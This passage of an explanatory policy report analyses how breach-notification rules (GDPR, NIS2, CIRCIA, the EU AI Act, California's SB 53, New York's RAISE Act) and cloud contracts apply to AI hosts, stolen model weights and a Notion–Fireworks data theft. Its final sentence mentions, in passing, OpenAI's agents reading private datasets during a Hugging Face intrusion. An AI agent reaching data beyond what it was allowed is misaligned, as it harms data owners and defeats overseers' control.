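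National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect early in 2027. It says the rule would cover any company in 16 sectors, including information technology, that is too large to count as a small business, along with some smaller ones. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites CISA's estimate that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, but warns that the final rule will settle who is covered and which incidents count.

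If such a rule had covered Fireworks, and Fireworks had recognised the late-October intrusion as substantial on the day it detected it, CISA would have had a report by 27 October, six days before Notion heard anything. CISA might have connected the report with others from the 14 platforms hit that autumn and warned likely targets. But CIRCIA would not have required Fireworks to tell Notion any sooner.

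Some American companies already have other deadlines. A publicly traded company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* adds that cleared defence contractors must report incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. Neither rule helps a typical tenant much. A serious breach at Replicate might not be material to its much larger owner, Cloudflare, and the four days start only once the company decides that it is.

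### When the 72 hours started for Notion's data

Three of Fireworks' messages to Notion, sent on 2, 6 and 8 November, could have started the GDPR's notification period. Suppose first that Notion was the controller of the stolen conversations and that these conversations included personal data about people in the EU.

The EDPB considers a controller "aware" once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, the controller may investigate briefly without counting as aware, but it has to start promptly.

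| Possible start | What Notion had been told | End of 72 hours | How well it fits the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November | The data was synthetic | Thursday 5 November | Poorly. This was a security incident, but apparently not a personal data breach |
| Friday 6 November | Attackers might have reached customer data | Monday 9 November | Arguably. Notion had a serious warning but no confirmation |
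| Sunday 8 November | The final dataset, which included real conversations | Wednesday 11 November | Well. Notion could now confirm the breach |

Notion should probably be considered aware of the breach from 8 November. When it was warned on the 6th, it immediately began another internal investigation, as a controller should under the guidance, and two days seems short enough for that. A regulator could still argue for the 6th, because under the same guidance a controller should in principle be considered aware once its processor has informed it of a breach. This would depend on whether "may have accessed" amounted to informing Notion of one.

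A cautious controller would count from 6 November. It could file a short report by the 9th, say that it did not yet know whether the attackers had taken personal data, and complete or withdraw the report later. Under other EDPB guidance, quoted in Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, notification need not wait for a full risk assessment. The deadline includes weekends, so a controller warned on a Friday afternoon has little more than one working day. The proposed 96-hour deadline would add another working day.

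The controller was usually the firm whose employees had typed the messages, and Notion was its processor. The 72 hours would then have started when Notion informed that firm. A firm that heard on 9 November had until the 12th to get the transcripts to the employees, find out what was in them and decide whether anyone was at risk. Few firms could finish in time, but they could file a first report before finishing.

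As a processor, Notion had to tell its customers without undue delay, but it had no 72-hour deadline. It wrote to them the day after it received the confirmed dataset, which seems prompt. Fireworks is harder to judge, because by Infobae's dates it first mentioned possible customer data to Notion thirteen days after detecting the intrusion. If Fireworks only established on 6 November that personal data might be involved, it told Notion at once, and no deadline was running during the previous two weeks.

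The GDPR requires both controllers and processors to have measures for quickly establishing whether a breach has occurred. The EDPB expects the first checks to be short except in exceptional cases. Tens of thousands of unlabelled files on development machines may have been such a case, but a regulator could reasonably ask why nobody at Fireworks knew that the files included real conversations.

The GDPR would still have covered the transcripts even though they lacked names. According to Lewis Silkin, the Council's text would clarify when data remains personal after names are replaced with codes. The same data could be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. Notion could trace the transcripts back to workspaces, so they would remain personal data for Notion. The thief mostly could not trace them, which would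 lower the risk. Under the proposed threshold, many employers could decide that the risk was not high and tell neither the authority nor their staff.

### Rules written for AI

Laws about AI models that mention stolen weights put the duties on the model's developer. The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, these developers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

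The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that follows, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Stealing a file does not directly cause any of these. The Commission's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, explicitly covers the exfiltration of weights. Signatories should make a first report of this or any other serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it.

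California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so this part of the law does not require a developer to report stolen weights if nobody has been hurt.

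New York's RAISE Act has a 72-hour reporting deadline. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the theft of a frontier model's weights if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It was planned to take effect on 1 January 2027.

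A company that only hosts other firms' models does not have these duties because it did not develop the models. Google both develops and hosts models, so it would have duties for its own models but not for a customer's. A host could also become responsible for a customer's model by retraining it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adding an adapter to a large model takes far less than that.

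The developer therefore depends on the host's warning. If a signatory to the EU code keeps weights on someone else's machines, its five days to report a theft begin when it becomes aware of the theft, however long the host has known. That developer has a strong reason to demand a short notification deadline in its hosting contract.

### Stolen weights that contain no personal data

Suppose an industrial pump manufacturer trains a model on its own repair manuals and keeps it on a hosting platform, and an intruder copies the weights. The model may have cost millions to develop, but it contains no information about any person.

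| Rule | Who would report | Who would receive the report | Does the theft of these weights trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller | Data protection authority, sometimes individuals | No |
| California's breach law | The owner of the data | Individuals, sometimes the attorney general | No |
| NIS2 | The host, if covered | National cybersecurity authority | Probably |
| CIRCIA, once in force | The host, if covered | CISA | Possibly |
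| US securities rules | A listed company | Investors | Only if the theft is material to that company |
| AI Act and its code | The developer of a systemic-risk model | AI Office | Not for a model this small |
| SB 53 | A frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |

The pump maker is not among the recipients. NIS2 comes closest to helping it, because the host would probably have to tell the authority within 24 hours. But copying a file does not harm the service the pump maker receives, so the host could argue that it need not tell customers about the incident. The separate duty to explain what customers can do helps less than it does with keys, because the owner of copied weights can do very little. The owner would still want to know, so that it could look for the stolen model in use, consider legal action or decide not to send the host its next model.

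The position changes if the weights contain personal data, as they sometimes do when a model has memorised parts of its training material. The EDPB said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting that data is insignificant, which authorities must assess case by case. The model's owner can make that assessment, but the host generally cannot, because it may not know what the owner trained the model on. A host that discovers that any customer's weights have been stolen would therefore be wise to tell the owner immediately and let the owner work out whether the GDPR applies.

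### What the contracts promise

A contract can fill the gap, but only if it defines customer data broadly enough. In its *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, Google promises to notify the customer promptly and without undue delay of an incident affecting customer data. It defines customer data as whatever the customer supplies through the service, which would include uploaded weights as well as prompts. Microsoft makes nearly the same promise in its standard terms and defines customer data to include all data and software that the customer provides. Amazon's data-processing addendum has long defined customer data as personal data only. The addendum could therefore require Amazon to notify a customer about prompts that contain personal data, but not about the pump maker's weights.

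AI hosts' terms differ more in what they offer. NVIDIA promises notice of a security incident on its cloud services "commensurate with applicable laws and regulations", which may add little if no law requires notice. In a customer agreement filed before its stock market listing, the AI cloud company CoreWeave promised to cover the customer's costs if a third party sued the customer over a security incident, unless the customer had caused the incident.

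| Provider | Relevant term | What it means for weights without personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Prompt notice of incidents affecting customer data | Covered, if the customer uploaded them |
| Microsoft | Prompt notice of incidents affecting customer data, including software | Covered, if the customer supplied them |
| Amazon | Notice without undue delay of incidents affecting personal data | Not covered by the data-processing addendum |
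| NVIDIA | Notice in line with applicable law | Uncertain, because few laws require it |
| CoreWeave | Payment of third-party claims over a security incident | The clause does not cover the owner's own loss |

CoreWeave's promise would have been valuable to a customer in Uber's position, with nearly 150,000 drivers who might sue. It would not help the pump maker, because nobody else has a claim over the stolen model. The pump maker would have to sue for its own loss, and cloud contracts commonly limit such claims to what the customer paid over the previous year. In a hypothetical case where the pump maker had paid $200,000 in fees that year and spent $3 million on the model, this limit would let it recover less than 7% of the model's cost.

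None of the three large cloud providers promises notice within a fixed number of hours in these terms. A provider has good reason to avoid a fixed deadline, since it would have to meet that deadline for every customer at once. But "without undue delay after becoming aware" leaves unclear, as the GDPR does, when awareness begins. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for notice within 24 hours of the provider confirming unauthorised access to any system that holds the customer's data, even if the provider does not yet know what the intruder took.

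Contracts can also require companies to pass a warning down the supply chain. If a Google customer is itself a processor, the addendum requires it to promptly forward Google's incident notices to the controller. A firm that buys from a company like Notion would do well to check that each supplier in the chain has made a similar promise, because one supplier that hasn't can delay notice to everyone below it.

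A promise not to keep data has to extend down the chain in the same way. Notion's *AI governance and security* says that model providers retain no data from Enterprise workspaces after processing and keep other workspaces' data for at most 30 days. Notion may have a claim against Fireworks for breaking its own promise to Notion, but a customer who relied on Notion's promise would have had no reason to think Fireworks held any data to steal.

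### Short deadlines and premature notices

The usual argument for a short deadline is that people can't protect themselves from a breach they don't know about. According to the EDPB, early reporting to an authority also allows it to advise the controller on whether to tell individuals. Early reports also help protect other companies, a point CISA's Chris Butera makes in MeriTalk's article.

A deadline that starts with awareness can also encourage people to avoid becoming aware. Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, told the EDPB that employees in some companies deliberately delayed informing senior managers because they wrongly believed this kept the 72 hours from starting. Rasle gave no figures, so it is hard to say how common this is. A rule that the 72 hours start when any employee responsible for security knows of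 the breach would remove this reason to delay.

The main argument against early notices is that there would be too many of them. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) summarises companies' fears that the proposed American rule would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, duplicate other reporting duties and require victims to hand over sensitive information. The concern about sensitive information is reasonable, because a detailed report written on the second day of a breach may describe a vulnerability that the company has not yet fixed.

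Companies also worry about how regulators will use what they report. Tim Hickman of the law firm White & Case (2026) welcomes a single EU entry point for reporting but expects it to have limited effect, because some reporting duties would remain outside it. He adds that a company that reports a breach risks parallel proceedings over the same facts in several EU countries. A company that fears this will want its lawyers to check every sentence, which delays the notice and makes it vaguer.

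Even the EU's data protection authorities accept part of this argument. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The EDPB also drafted a common reporting form in June. Regulators have little reason to support fewer and later reports unless many of those they receive are of little use.

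These objections apply much more strongly to formal reports to authorities than to a short private message telling customers which keys to replace. Braintrust sent one within a day and Phala within about four hours, so small companies can do it. Yet the law does little to require such a message. A key to an Amazon account is not normally personal data, so its theft alone may not trigger the GDPR, and such keys are not on California's list either. NIS2 requires the provider to tell customers how to protect themselves, but sets no deadline in hours.

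Lawmakers could correct this by setting separate deadlines for the two kinds of notice. A host could have 24 hours to warn customers that someone may have their keys, and 96 hours to send the authorities a considered report on personal data. The 24-hour deadline would apply only where customers can do something useful at once.

### Proposals for more openness about cloud flaws

All these deadlines start with an incident, so a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited generally does not trigger them. This helps explain how Replicate, SAP and Microsoft could each wait months before telling the public about Wiz's findings. Sara Ann Brackett argues in an Atlantic Council policy brief (2026) that governments should stop leaving this kind of disclosure to the providers.

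Brackett mainly objects that providers choose which flaws to reveal. In 2024, Google and Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in their cloud services, but each company decides what is critical, and less serious flaws can go unrecorded. A flaw without a CVE cannot enter CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. That catalogue had 1,551 entries in March 2026, compared with 339,010 in the main US database, so it is one of the few lists short enough for a security team to work through.

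Secrecy also makes it harder to discover that several companies have the same flaw. Cloud services often rely on the same open-source software, as the NVIDIA toolkit flaw showed, but no one is responsible for checking whether a problem found at one provider exists at the others. Volunteers run a database of known cloud flaws with support from Wiz, but they cannot require providers to contribute. Brackett wants the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to set up a government-backed system for sharing this information and give priority to flaws that several large providers have in common.

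A provider that has fixed a flaw may still fear that disclosing it would make the company look less secure than those that disclose nothing. This is an argument for requiring all providers to disclose. But customers could not learn from a CVE alone how long the flaw existed or which logs the provider searched.

Brackett is particularly concerned about newer specialist AI clouds, whose security teams may be less experienced than those of the largest providers. Customers may accept this because graphics processors are scarce and they want access quickly. She proposes a centre where AI companies and the government would share information about attacks. She would also use CIRCIA to introduce reporting requirements specific to cloud services. Both proposals depend on CISA, which by March 2026 had lost staff and had no confirmed director. If the agency can't analyse the reports it receives, requiring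 more of them will mainly add work for the victims.

Brackett's most useful proposal for customers of AI hosts may be to bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board, which got Microsoft to correct its account of the 2023 email breach. The US government dissolved the board in early 2025. Brackett wants a new one to have more staff, clear criteria for choosing cases and the power to demand evidence. She also wants any board for AI incidents to examine cloud breaches. The outside groups that studied the Hugging Face intrusion could not demand evidence. A board with that power could have determined which private datasets OpenAI's agents had read.
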